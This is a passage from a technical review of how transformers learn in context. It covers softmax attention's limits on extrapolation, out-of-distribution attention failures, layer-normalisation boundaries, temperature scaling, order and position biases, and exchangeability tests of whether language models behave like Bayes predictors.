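The flattening also affects queries inside the range. With $Q=0.1$ and a query of 3, the layer predicts 4.39, although the prompt contains the correct label, 6. The smoother pulls predictions towards the average of the labels in the prompt, whereas ridge regression pulls them towards the average training task.

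### Ways past the largest label

With enough examples, the limit may never matter. Suppose the inputs come from a standard normal distribution and the prompt is infinitely long. Weighting this distribution by $e^{ax_i}$ moves its mean from 0 to $a$. With $Q=1$ and a query $x$, the weighted average of the inputs is therefore $x$, and the weighted average of the labels is $wx$, the correct prediction. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, with normally distributed inputs and an unlimited prompt, a softmax head makes the same prediction as a linear attention head, apart from a constant.

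This works because an infinite normal sample contains inputs of every size, which a real prompt does not. The largest of 40 standard normal inputs is about 2.2 on average. A prompt needs about 740 examples to contain, on average, one input above 3, and about $10^{23}$ to contain one above 10.

A transformer can also get past the limit with a short prompt, because it multiplies each attention head's output by learned weights that can be large or negative. He, Pan and colleagues, in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), trained softmax attention with several heads on linear regression and found that the heads' output weights sum to zero, so some heads add their average of the labels and others subtract theirs.

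Two heads are enough for the example above, one with $Q=0.01$ and the other with $Q=-0.01$. For the query 10, their averages are 4.133 and 3.867. Multiplying the difference, 0.266, by 75 gives 19.97, almost exactly the right answer. When the scores are small, each head outputs the plain average of the labels plus or minus a small term proportional to the query. Subtracting one output from the other removes the plain average and leaves the term proportional to the query, which can grow without limit. He and colleagues call the resulting predictor debiased gradient descent. They also show that twice as many softmax heads can approximate any set of linear attention heads, provided the inputs are centred on zero.

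The drawback is the same as with linear attention, because the multiplier 75 is right only for prompts whose inputs are spread out like 1, 2 and 3. If the examples are (2, 4), (4, 8) and (6, 12), the same two heads predict about 80 for the query 10, although the correct answer is still 20.

The averaging limit is a strict bound only for a single layer that outputs a weighted average of labels. In a deeper transformer, residual connections carry the query past the attention layer, so a feed-forward layer could in principle multiply it by a slope that earlier layers computed. In a language model, the values are long vectors that later layers turn into probabilities for every token, so the model can produce a word that doesn't occur in the prompt.

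### Attention to the wrong examples

A softmax layer can also fail when the right answer is in the prompt. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse a task in which every input is one of $K$ orthogonal unit vectors, called features. Each feature occurs equally often in the prompt, and the labels are those of the regression testbed without noise. The layer only has to find the examples with the same input as the query and copy their label.

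Two kinds of attention weight determine whether it does. For a query equal to feature $v$, and any other feature $v'$,

$$\alpha_v=v^\top Qv,\qquad \beta_{v',v}=v'^\top Qv.$$

The first is the score of the correct feature and the second is the score of a wrong one. The share of attention that goes to the correct feature is

$$A=\frac{e^{\alpha_v}}{e^{\alpha_v}+\sum_{v'\ne v}e^{\beta_{v',v}}}.$$

Training raises $\alpha$ and lowers $\beta$. If the labels have variance 1 and the wrong features get shares $A_n$, the expected squared error for that query is $(1-A)^2+\sum_n A_n^2$.

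Now consider an input shift that replaces the training features with new ones, $u_1,\dots,u_K$, which are also at right angles to one another. Deng and colleagues prove that the scores become

$$\alpha_{u_k}=c\,\big[\lVert Pu_k\rVert^2-(u_k\cdot\bar v)^2\big],\qquad \beta_{u_n,u_k}=c\,\big[Pu_n\cdot Pu_k-(u_n\cdot\bar v)(u_k\cdot\bar v)\big].$$

Here $P$ projects a vector onto the span of the training features, $\bar v$ is the unit vector in their average direction, and $c$ grows as training lowers the loss. The first term in each bracket measures how much of the new features lies in that span, and the second depends on where in the span they lie.

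Suppose there are ten features and the new ones are at right angles to every training feature. Every projection is zero, so every score is zero, and each feature, including the correct one, gets $e^0/(10\,e^0)$, a tenth of the attention. The layer therefore predicts the average of the ten labels. If the correct label is 3 and the other nine average to zero, the prediction is 0.3.

Between the familiar features and this extreme, the attention declines gradually. The table applies the theorem to ten features, with training stopped at a total loss of 0.01 ($c\approx4.06$), when each new feature tilts out of the training space by the same angle, each in a direction of its own:

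| Angle from the training features | Attention on the correct feature | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 87% | 0.02 |
| 30° | 70% | 0.10 |
| 45° | 46% | 0.33 |
| 60° | 23% | 0.65 |
| 90° | 10% | 0.90 |

Always answering zero would give an error of 1. Deng and colleagues describe the 90° case as random guessing, which slightly understates the layer's performance, since copying one of the ten labels at random would give an error of 1.8. But the answer is in the prompt and the labels have no noise, so a Bayes predictor would make no error, and all the error in the last column is Bayes gap.

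### Guessing in a familiar space

More surprisingly, the layer can fail in the same way even when the new features span the same space as the old ones. This happens when the query points in the average direction $\bar v$. The two terms in each bracket are then equal, so every score is zero and attention is again uniform.

Two features are enough to see why. Let the training features be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that $\bar v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Both have the same component along $\bar v$. If $Q$ used that component, it would add the same amount to both scores, and softmax ignores any amount that is added to every score. Training therefore gets no benefit from using the direction $\bar v$, and the trained matrix is

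$$Q=\frac c2\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer responds only to the difference between the two coordinates. Rotating the features by 45° gives $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. For the first, the difference is zero, so the layer splits its attention evenly. The second lies entirely in the direction the layer uses, so the layer's attention is as good as in training.

The same thing happens with ten features. If one new feature points along $\bar v$, the layer gives it a tenth of the attention on queries for that feature, while each of the other nine still gets 87% on its own queries. An average error over all queries would make this shift look mild, although the predictions for queries about the new feature are useless.

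The signs of the features matter too. Reversing one of the ten features, from $v_1$ to $-v_1$, gives its component along $\bar v$ the opposite sign from the others'. When the reversed feature is the query, this raises the scores of the wrong features, and attention to the correct one falls from 87% to 74%.

Deng and colleagues also asked how further training on the new features affects the model's performance on the old ones. They assumed that each new feature overlaps only with its own old counterpart, by an amount $\gamma_k$. Under this assumption, training on the new features always raises the correct score for the old ones, in proportion to $\gamma_k^2$. The wrong scores fall if $\gamma_k$ and $\gamma_n$ have the same sign and rise if they have opposite signs. They also simulated a case with two features, keeping the first unchanged and varying the second. Performance on the old features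 got worse when the second was nearly reversed and improved when its overlap was positive or only slightly negative.

The researchers looked for similar patterns in BERT, a language model from 2018, by rotating its internal vectors before the last layer in a paraphrase recognition task. Rotating different sets of dimensions gave two different error curves, both of which also appeared in their small transformers. Retraining the last layer hurt performance on the original task most when the rotation was close to 180°, and very little around 90°. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a model trained on fiction made more errors on government, telephone and magazine texts the less they resembled fiction. Travel texts didn't follow this pattern. These results suggest that the geometry matters beyond the one-layer model, but they aren't evidence about in-context learning,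 because the tests used BERT as an ordinary classifier, without examples in the prompt.

### Boundary values in deeper transformers

Full transformers aren't subject to the strict averaging limit, but their predictions often flatten too. Naim and Asher (2025), in *Analyzing limits for in-context learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on one-variable polynomials, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. On new functions from the same distribution, the networks did about as well as least squares for every degree up to six. Networks trained only on degrees 1, 3 and 5 did almost as well on degrees 2 and 4 as networks trained on those degrees.

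Outside the training range, the predictions rose with the function up to some value and then stayed there. Naim and Asher call this limit a boundary value. They had reported boundary values a year earlier for linear functions, where the predictions became constant and then, further out, close to random. Enlarging the network from 22.5 to 38 million parameters hardly improved the predictions.

To find the cause, they removed one component at a time. Networks without feed-forward layers still had boundary values, but removing layer normalisation allowed much larger outputs. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a deep network from growing too large. It turns the vector $(x,0)$ into $(1,-1)$ whether $x$ is 1 or 1,000. Real vectors have many other entries, so moderate changes in $x$ still change the result.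 But once $x$ is much larger than all the other entries, the normalised vector stops changing, and so does the prediction.

The errors show how much this matters. The table is for straight lines $y=ax+b$, with inputs still between −1 and 1 but larger coefficients than in training. The last column isn't from the experiment. It is the calculated error of a predictor that knows the line exactly but can't go beyond ±2, the largest label possible in training:

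| Coefficients between | With layer normalisation | Without it | Always answering zero | Exact, but capped at ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 | 0.46 | 0 |
| ±2 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| ±3 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 4.14 | 0.46 |
| ±5 | 4.00 | 2.99 | 11.56 | 3.5 |
| ±10 | 27.85 | 25.44 | 46.92 | 26.0 |

The normalised network's errors are close to those of the capped predictor throughout, which is consistent with a boundary near the largest training label. Removing layer normalisation reduces the error tenfold at ±2 but by only 9% at ±10, so layer normalisation can't be the main reason for the failure on much steeper lines. Naim and Asher's proof about layer normalisation covers a different case, in which the examples stay fixed and the query becomes very large.

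Naim and Asher also explain why removing the normalisation isn't enough in that case. In their networks, the query can attend to itself, and its score with itself grows with $x^2$, while its score with an example grows only with $x\,x_i$. In a head that multiplies these products by 1, a query of 10 scores 100 with itself and 30 with an example at 3, so practically all the attention stays on the query. As the query grows, the output approaches a straight line whose slope and intercept depend mainly on the network's weights and hardly at all on the examples. They conclude that transformers can't learn in context from inputs with very large embeddings. Their argument covers a single attention layer in the limit of an infinite query, so it doesn't give a threshold for how large is too large. A layer that excludes the query from its own attention, like the one in Deng and colleagues' theory, avoids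 this particular problem.

They also blame softmax, because it is sensitive to the scale of its scores. The scores 1, 1.02, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.1 all get weights of 19% to 21%. If all five are multiplied by 100, the largest gets 99%. The head therefore either averages the examples almost equally or relies almost entirely on one. A follow-up, *SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2026), again traces failures under simple shifts partly to softmax and proposes a different scoring function.

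Training on a wider range moves the boundary but makes predictions less precise. A network trained on inputs and coefficients between −10 and 10 had a squared error of 0.13 on lines with coefficients within ±1 and 0.49 on those within ±10. A network trained on values between −100 and 100 had squared errors above 2,000 on both, so its predictions were off by about 47. That is small compared with its training labels (typically around 3,300) but far too large for labels below 2.

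### Adjusting the temperature

If shifted inputs make the scores too large or too small, one could rescale them without retraining the model by changing the attention temperature $\tau$, which divides every score before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads the attention more evenly.

In the one-layer smoother, this exactly corrects for a uniform change of scale. Doubling all the inputs makes every score four times larger, since a score multiplies two inputs. Setting $\tau=4$ restores the original weights. In a linear task the labels have also doubled, so their weighted average doubles, as it should.

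*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* derives the best temperature for a tractable approximation of softmax on linear regression with $d$ inputs. The training inputs and slopes have variance 1. If the test inputs have variance $a$, the test slopes variance $b$ and the label noise variance $\sigma^2$, then with $n$ examples the formula is roughly

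$$\tau\approx a+\frac1n\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+a\,d\Big).$$

With long prompts, $\tau$ approaches $a$, which is 4 when the inputs double. With 20 inputs, 40 examples and no noise, $\tau$ is 6. The excess over $a$ shrinks the predictions to compensate for chance fluctuations in a short prompt. Noisier labels require a higher temperature for the same reason, and this effect also fades as the prompt gets longer. A shift in the mean of the inputs needs no correction because the model's normalisation removes the mean.

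In simulations with 50 inputs, using the best temperature after a change in input variance brought the error back close to that of the ideal ridge predictor. The paper also tested Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, on science questions, with wrong answers in some of the examples. Adjusting the temperature improved its accuracy, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers, as the formula predicts for noise. This experiment didn't shift the questions themselves, so it supports the part of the formula about noise but leaves the part about inputs untested in language models. The paper chose the temperature for Llama using a rule of thumb based on the ratio of the variance of the raw scores to their mean.

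Changing the temperature helps only if the scores still contain some information about which example is right. In Deng and colleagues' setting, tilting the features by 45° halves all the scores, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise the attention on the correct feature from 46% back to 87%. At 90°, every score is zero, so the layer averages all ten labels at any temperature. In the first example, no temperature raises the prediction for the query 10 above 6.

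### Replacing the exponential

A more drastic change is to replace the exponential in softmax. It can be written as

$$e^s=1+s+\frac{s^2}{2}+\frac{s^3}{6}+\cdots,$$

and polynomial attention uses a polynomial of the score $s$ instead. Keeping only the term $s$ gives linear attention, whose weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. Keeping the first few terms of the series, and normalising, comes close to softmax for small scores. Pari and colleagues (2026) found that polynomial attention did better on regression when they started training from the linear form than when they started the same model near softmax. The averaging limit suggests a reason, since a model that starts near softmax first has to learn how to undo the averaging, for instance by setting heads against each other, while the linear form can extrapolate from the start. But the linear form also starts out with linear attention's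 sensitivity to the scale of the inputs, so an advantage on familiar prompts needn't carry over to prompts with larger inputs.

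## The order and position of examples

The formulas for linear attention and for a single layer of softmax attention both sum terms over the examples, so their results don't depend on the order of the examples. The Bayes predictor's answer doesn't depend on order either, as long as the examples are independent given the task. The probability of the prompt under each task is then a product with one factor per example, so every order gives the same posterior. Order is evidence about the task only when the examples depend on one another, as the symbols of a Markov chain do.

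Language models respond to the order of examples, even when it carries no information. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with that of choosing different ones. For each task, they drew 10 sets of examples, arranged each set in 10 orders and scored the answers to 500 test questions. Across 15 models, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed, and 2.3 points when only the examples changed. The choice of examples caused 46% more variation than order did on mathematics problems, but only 9% more on classification tasks.

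The effect of order isn't pure noise, because an order that did well on a separate set of questions usually did well on the test questions too. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another. In the classification tasks, Li and colleagues defined each order relative to a list sorted by label, so a good order was largely a good sequence of labels. (Models also lean towards recent labels, which is a bias of its own.)

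The position of the whole block of examples also matters. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) reports that moving an unchanged block from the start of the prompt to the end could change accuracy by 20 percentage points or more and flip nearly half of a model's predictions. Most of the ten models did better with the examples early, though the preference was weaker in larger models. Such large changes are the worst cases, and order often matters much less. In the classification and regression tests of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the standard deviation of the loss across different orders was only about 11% of its mean.

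### Lost in the middle

Models often find a fact in a long prompt more easily when it is near the beginning or the end. Nelson Liu and colleagues named this effect "lost in the middle" in 2023, after finding a U-shaped relationship between accuracy and the position of the relevant document. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), large models reading natural text usually do better with facts near the end than near the beginning, though not always.

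How accuracy varies with position also depends on the task. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, accuracy was lowest in the middle when models had to fill in missing words or paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. The paper attributes this peak to surface cues, such as words that the missing sentence shares with its neighbours, rather than to better understanding of the middle of the document.

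### Why the causal mask favours early positions

Some of this unevenness comes from the architecture. Take three tokens and suppose that every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the output at the third position is an equal mix of all three tokens. In the second layer, the third position again averages three vectors, but these are no longer the original tokens. The first is still purely token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one third token 1. The first token's share of the final output is therefore

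$$\frac13\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13\Big)=\frac{11}{18}\approx61\%,$$

up from 33% after one layer. The second token has 28% and the third only 11%, although no layer preferred any position.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this drift doesn't depend on even attention. Let $P_T(j)$ be the share of token $j$ in the output at some later position after $T$ layers. If the weight matrices stay bounded, then

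$$\lim_{T\to\infty}P_T(1)=1,\qquad P_T(j)\le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^T\quad\text{for }j>1,$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $\varepsilon$. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so at every layer each position takes in at least a little of every earlier one. The first position can attend only to itself, so it never takes in anything else. Influence keeps flowing towards it and none flows back. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

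Many models also encode position in a way that favours nearby tokens. A simple method, the decay mask, subtracts $m$ times the distance from each attention score, so that within one layer the weight on a token $x$ positions back falls roughly as $e^{-mx}$. Over $T$ layers, however, influence can reach that token through many intermediate stops. Wu and colleagues show that the number of such paths changes the total to approximately

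$$\binom{T+x}{x}\,e^{-mx},$$

which peaks at a distance of about $T/(e^m-1)$. With $m=0.5$, the peak is about 18 tokens back after 12 layers and 37 tokens back after 24. A stronger decay moves it closer and more layers move it further away. Rotary encoding, another common method, turns the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their position. Under the paper's assumptions it has a similar but much weaker effect.

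To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the item in a sequence that matched a query and return its label. They then swapped the positions of the correct item and a rival with an identical vector, so that only position could explain a difference in accuracy. When the correct item's position was random in training, deeper networks favoured early items more, regardless of positional encoding, and the decay mask reduced this preference most. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions and the network had a positional encoding. With the causal mask alone, networks could learn to favour the beginning but not the end.

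### Residual connections and the U-shape

Wu and colleagues' theorem predicts that a very deep network should depend almost entirely on its first token, which real language models don't. They left the discrepancy as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, resolve it by including the residual connections. They replace the attention matrix $A_t$ of layer $t$ with a mixture,

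$$R_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_t$ is the relative weight of attention in that layer. The table continues the example with three tokens, giving the shares of the first, second and third token in the last output:

| Layers | Attention only ($\lambda=1$) | Half attention, half residual ($\lambda=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
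| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 10 | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0.002% | 90%, 8%, 2% |

After two or three layers with residual connections, the middle token has the smallest share, so the shares form a U-shape. After ten layers, the first token dominates. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that with a constant mixture, the first token always dominates eventually. Later tokens keep some influence at infinite depth only if the weights $\lambda_t$ shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

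For networks of ordinary depth, they identify three forces that affect how much influence each token has. The causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens with every layer, while stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour recent tokens keep it near the end of the sequence. The balance depends on $\lambda_t$, which they estimate for each layer by comparing the size of the attention update with that of the vectors it is added to.

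They tested the theory on 30 combinations of model and text collection, using ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured a token's influence by how much the probability of the predicted next word changed when they perturbed the token slightly. They then compared the measured and predicted distributions of influence across the prompt by calculating how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. As a share of the prompt's length, this distance was 0.62 when the prediction used attention alone, 0.60 when it used a fixed half-and-half mixture and 0.09 when it used the measured $\lambda_t$.

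The half-and-half mixture does hardly better than no residual connection because the shift toward earlier positions compounds across layers. If attention is even, each layer multiplies the average position of influence, counted from the start of the prompt, by $1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and 36 layers, the average ends up $0.75^{36}$, or 0.003%, of the way into the prompt. The average would stay in the middle only if $\lambda$ were about 0.04.

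The fit is most impressive for the five models whose positional encoding resembles the decay mask, because their predicted attention used only the mask and the encoding, not any text. For the five models with rotary encoding, the prediction included the models' own average attention patterns, so a good match is less surprising. In both groups $\lambda_t$ comes from the trained network, so the theory explains how the profile follows from the mixture but not why training produces that mixture.

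Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the exact influence curve for an untrained network, where attention is nearly even because queries and keys are random. The curve is high at the start, low in the middle and has a spike at the last token. Chowdhury finds the same curve in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, with or without rotary encoding. After training, the U-shape remained, with extra spikes where one document in the prompt ended and another began. However, the measured curves are on a logarithmic scale, which makes a spike visible even if it is a tiny share of the total.

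Both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk and colleagues acknowledge that influence is not the same as accuracy. A small change to the first token may greatly affect the output without the model being any better at recalling what the first example said. The weakness in the middle can also change with training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed a language model, Hunyuan-A13B, through further training on long documents. At first the model had most trouble with facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through the text, but this trouble lessened considerably with training. The architecture therefore seems to set a starting tendency that training data can strengthen or weaken.

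### A preference for functions that ignore order

A different analysis of untrained transformers suggests that they are biased towards functions that ignore order. *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel, 2024) studies a transformer with one block in the limit of infinite width. In this limit, training amounts to Bayesian inference with a Gaussian process as the prior over functions. Any function can be written as a sum of basic patterns. As with the Fourier coefficients earlier, the network shrinks each pattern according to its prior variance, so the number of training sequences needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to that variance. The variances add up to a fixed total of about 1.

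If the training data and the untrained network treat all positions alike, patterns that turn into one another when the tokens are reordered must have equal variance. A pattern that depends only on how often each symbol occurs doesn't change under reordering, so it needn't split the variance with others. A preference for one position among 100 belongs to a family of 99 patterns that do, so each can have at most 1/99 of the total variance. Learning such a preference takes on the order of 99 times as many training sequences as learning a pattern with nearly all of the variance.

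This result doesn't contradict the drift towards early tokens, which requires at least two layers. With one layer and uniform attention, every token has equal weight. The result is about which functions are easy to learn in training, and it doesn't show how much order sensitivity a deep network learns from data in which order matters.

### Exchangeability and imagined data

Order also provides a way to test whether a language model's predictions could come from a Bayes predictor at all. A predictor is exchangeable if reordering the examples never changes the probability of the whole sequence:

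$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n)})\quad\text{for every reordering }\sigma.$$

The add-one rule for coins passes the exchangeability test. For example, it gives heads, heads, tails a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac1{12}$ and tails, heads, heads a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac12=\frac1{12}$. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) use de Finetti's theorem to explain why this matters. If a predictor is exchangeable for sequences of every length, it behaves exactly like a Bayes predictor that has some prior over tasks and treats examples as independent given the task. The test doesn't require knowing the prior, which makes it convenient for language models.

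Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property:

$$p(z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\quad\text{for every }k\ge1.$$

In other words, letting the model imagine further data shouldn't change its prediction on average. After three heads in four flips, the add-one rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. Now let it imagine a fifth flip. With probability 2/3 this is heads and the prediction rises to 5/7, and with probability 1/3 it is tails and the prediction falls to 4/7. The average is

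$$\frac23\cdot\frac57+\frac13\cdot\frac47=\frac23,$$

as it should be, since the imagined flip adds no real evidence.

A predictor can pass the martingale test without being exchangeable. Suppose its predicted probability of heads starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each new flip (to 1 for heads, to 0 for tails). A prediction $p$ then moves to $(p+1)/2$ with probability $p$ and to $p/2$ otherwise, which averages to $p$. But the predictor gives the sequence THH a probability of 7.8% and HHT only 4.7%. A language model with the kind of forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found could therefore pass a martingale test, even though no Bayes predictor for a fixed coin forgets.

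Falck and colleagues motivate the test with a clinical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company might ask a language model to generate the other 50 outcomes many times and stop the trial early if they look bad. If the model's predictions drift as generated patients are added to its context, the decision depends on how many patients it generates before the one being predicted.

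### Tests on language models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model observations from a known source and had it generate many continuations. One statistic compared the average of the early generated values with the average of the late ones, and a second tested whether the change between them was related to earlier generated values. They counted a result as a violation if it fell outside the range that a Bayes predictor would produce by chance.

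With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 more generated by the model, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more frequent with 100 generated flips. The models did worse on numbers from a normal distribution, where all except GPT-3.5 clearly failed after 100 observations and 50 generated numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a task described in words, about patients with and without a symptom. As the coin-flip prompt grew, uncertainty about the coin fell more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than Bayes' rule requires.

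They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are the weakest evidence for this because, as they acknowledge, a longer continuation gives a model more chances to go off course. If the chance is 1% at each step, the model has a 63% chance of going off course within 100 steps, even if it follows Bayes' rule the rest of the time. The failures on normally distributed numbers are stronger evidence because the continuations were shorter than the prompts.

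Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers drawn separately from the model removed most of the drift. They interpret this as a mostly temporary violation of the martingale property, but note that a stable average doesn't prove the property holds. A model that copied its first answer forever would also have a stable average, so settling is weak evidence of inference.

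### The price of an arbitrary order

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models aren't exchangeable but argue that the size of the violation, which they measure in log loss, matters more than its existence. When the data come from the Bayes predictor's own distribution, another predictor's expected extra loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

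This extra loss splits into two parts. Let $b$ be the Bayes prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q_g$ over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,$$

where $J$ is never negative and is zero only if order makes no difference to the outcomes being scored. Suppose the Bayes predictor gives heads a probability of 0.7, and the model says 0.6 for half the orders and 0.8 for the other half. The average prediction is perfect, so the first term is zero. But anyone who uses a single order pays $J$, which here is 0.036 bits per prediction. Such a model is Bayesian on average over orders and wrong for every one of them.

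Chlon and colleagues found something close to this in two Qwen2.5 language models. They gave the models 256 random symbols and compared the prediction of the next one with a Bayes predictor's. The table gives the divergence in bits:

| Symbols and model | One order | Average over orders |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, 7 billion parameters | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Two symbols, 14 billion parameters | 0.011 | 0.001 |
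| Four symbols, 7 billion parameters | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Four symbols, 14 billion parameters | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The columns compute the divergence in opposite directions, which matters little when the divergence is this small. Averaging removes roughly 80% to 90% of the gap, so most of the departure from Bayes' rule in this test came from the arbitrary order. When the prompt contained only a few symbols, the averaged predictions were also much closer to the Bayes predictor than to the raw frequencies.

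The gap for one order matters more than its size suggests. By the earlier estimate of $1/(2n)$ nats per free parameter, an ideal predictor estimating a coin's bias loses only 0.003 bits on the next flip after 256 flips. The smaller Qwen model loses another 0.020 bits. An ideal predictor would lose 0.020 bits after only about 36 flips. Chlon and colleagues also prove a bound on how much orders can differ when the average divergence is small. At 0.020 bits, the bound allows typical differences of up to 17 percentage points between two orders.

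On real questions, dependence on order often raised the loss only slightly. For 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaging the predictions over 16 orders lowered the loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats and barely changed accuracy. When the prompt contained a set of documents to answer from, averaging lowered the loss by 0.10 nats per token for a Qwen model and 0.01 for a Llama model.

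Chlon and colleagues traced part of the effect to positional encoding. They restarted the position count at every example, so the encoding no longer indicated which example came first. The variance between orders fell about 21-fold on the symbol task, while the loss rose by 0.02 nats. In a second task, where the first example determined the answer, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

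They also trained small transformers without positional encoding and found no sensitivity to order. This result was guaranteed because the networks' readout was order-invariant by design, so it doesn't justify their conclusion that the encoding, rather than the architecture, breaks exchangeability. In a language model, the causal mask distinguishes positions even without an encoding, as Wu and colleagues' experiments showed.

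Falck and colleagues showed that the models they tested don't behave exactly like a Bayes predictor for independent examples, and that generated data are a poor substitute for real patients. Chlon and colleagues showed that two later models predict the next symbol nearly as well as such a predictor when the prompt is long and the task is simple. These findings are compatible because a small loss per step can add up to a clear violation over many steps. A hundred generated flips at 0.02 bits each would accumulate 2 bits of divergence, enough to distort a statistic computed from the whole continuation.

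Neither result rules out a Bayes predictor with a prior that tasks change over time, a possibility raised earlier for coin flips. Failing an exchangeability test shows only that the model doesn't treat the examples as independent. Treating them as dependent may be reasonable for web text, most of which has a meaningful order, but harmful when the examples are shuffled.

### Masks that ignore order

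One remedy is to make the network insensitive to the order of the examples. Several groups have replaced the causal mask with one that lets all the examples attend to each other and removed the information about their positions, so that the prediction for a new query depends only on the set of examples. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this still doesn't guarantee exchangeability.

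Their counterexample uses three coin flips. The first two are independent and land heads with probability 2/3. For the third, the predictor gives tails a probability equal to the share of heads so far. Swapping the first two flips doesn't change this prediction, so the predictor satisfies the condition the mask enforces. But it gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of $\frac23\cdot\frac23\cdot1=\frac49$, and the same outcomes in the order heads, tails, heads only $\frac23\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac12=\frac19$. It also fails the martingale test, because the average probability of heads is 2/3 for the first flip and 1/3 for the third.

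The mask makes each prediction independent of the order of the examples before it. Exchangeability also requires predictions after different numbers of examples to be consistent with a single prior, and no mask of this kind guarantees that. A network has to learn this consistency from the data, whichever mask it uses.

In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, the special mask didn't help. They trained transformers with each mask on noisy functions from a Gaussian process, where the order of the examples carries no information. On sequences no longer than those in training, the two masks did about equally well. On longer ones, the causal mask did about 10% better, and it needed up to 20% less training. It also requires much less computation when a model generates a long sequence. With the special mask, every new example changes the vectors of all earlier ones, so the model must recompute them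 at each step, and the total computation grows with the cube of the sequence's length. The causal mask lets the model store and reuse the earlier vectors, so the computation grows with the square.

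## Label words and label counts in language-model prompts

A language model classifies text by outputting a label word, so a bias toward one word over another can determine the classification. This bias accounts for part of the sensitivity to order that Li and colleagues found in classification.

### Frequent labels, recent labels and common words

Take a prompt for sorting film reviews:

*Great fun → positive, Dull → negative, Superb cast → positive, Charming → positive, It has its moments →*

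When three of the four example reviews in a prompt are labelled "positive", the model is more likely to label the last review "positive" too, regardless of its content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) call this majority label bias in *Calibrate Before Use*. They tested GPT-3 on SST-2, a balanced set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. With four examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter version strongly favoured the more common label. On questions of fact, such as where someone was born, 50% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although the correct answer was among those four only 25% of the time.

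Moving the negative example to the end leaves the counts unchanged but can reverse the preference:

*Great fun → positive, Superb cast → positive, Charming → positive, Dull → negative, It has its moments →*

With labels in this order, the model predicted "negative" nearly 90% of the time. This recency bias outweighed the effect of the majority label. It also appeared in the factual questions, where the model over-repeated the last two answers in the prompt nearly twice as much as the first two. For some sets of four film reviews, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54% to 93%.

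A preference for common words needs no examples at all. Suppose the prompt is just

*Frida Kahlo was a Mexican painter →*

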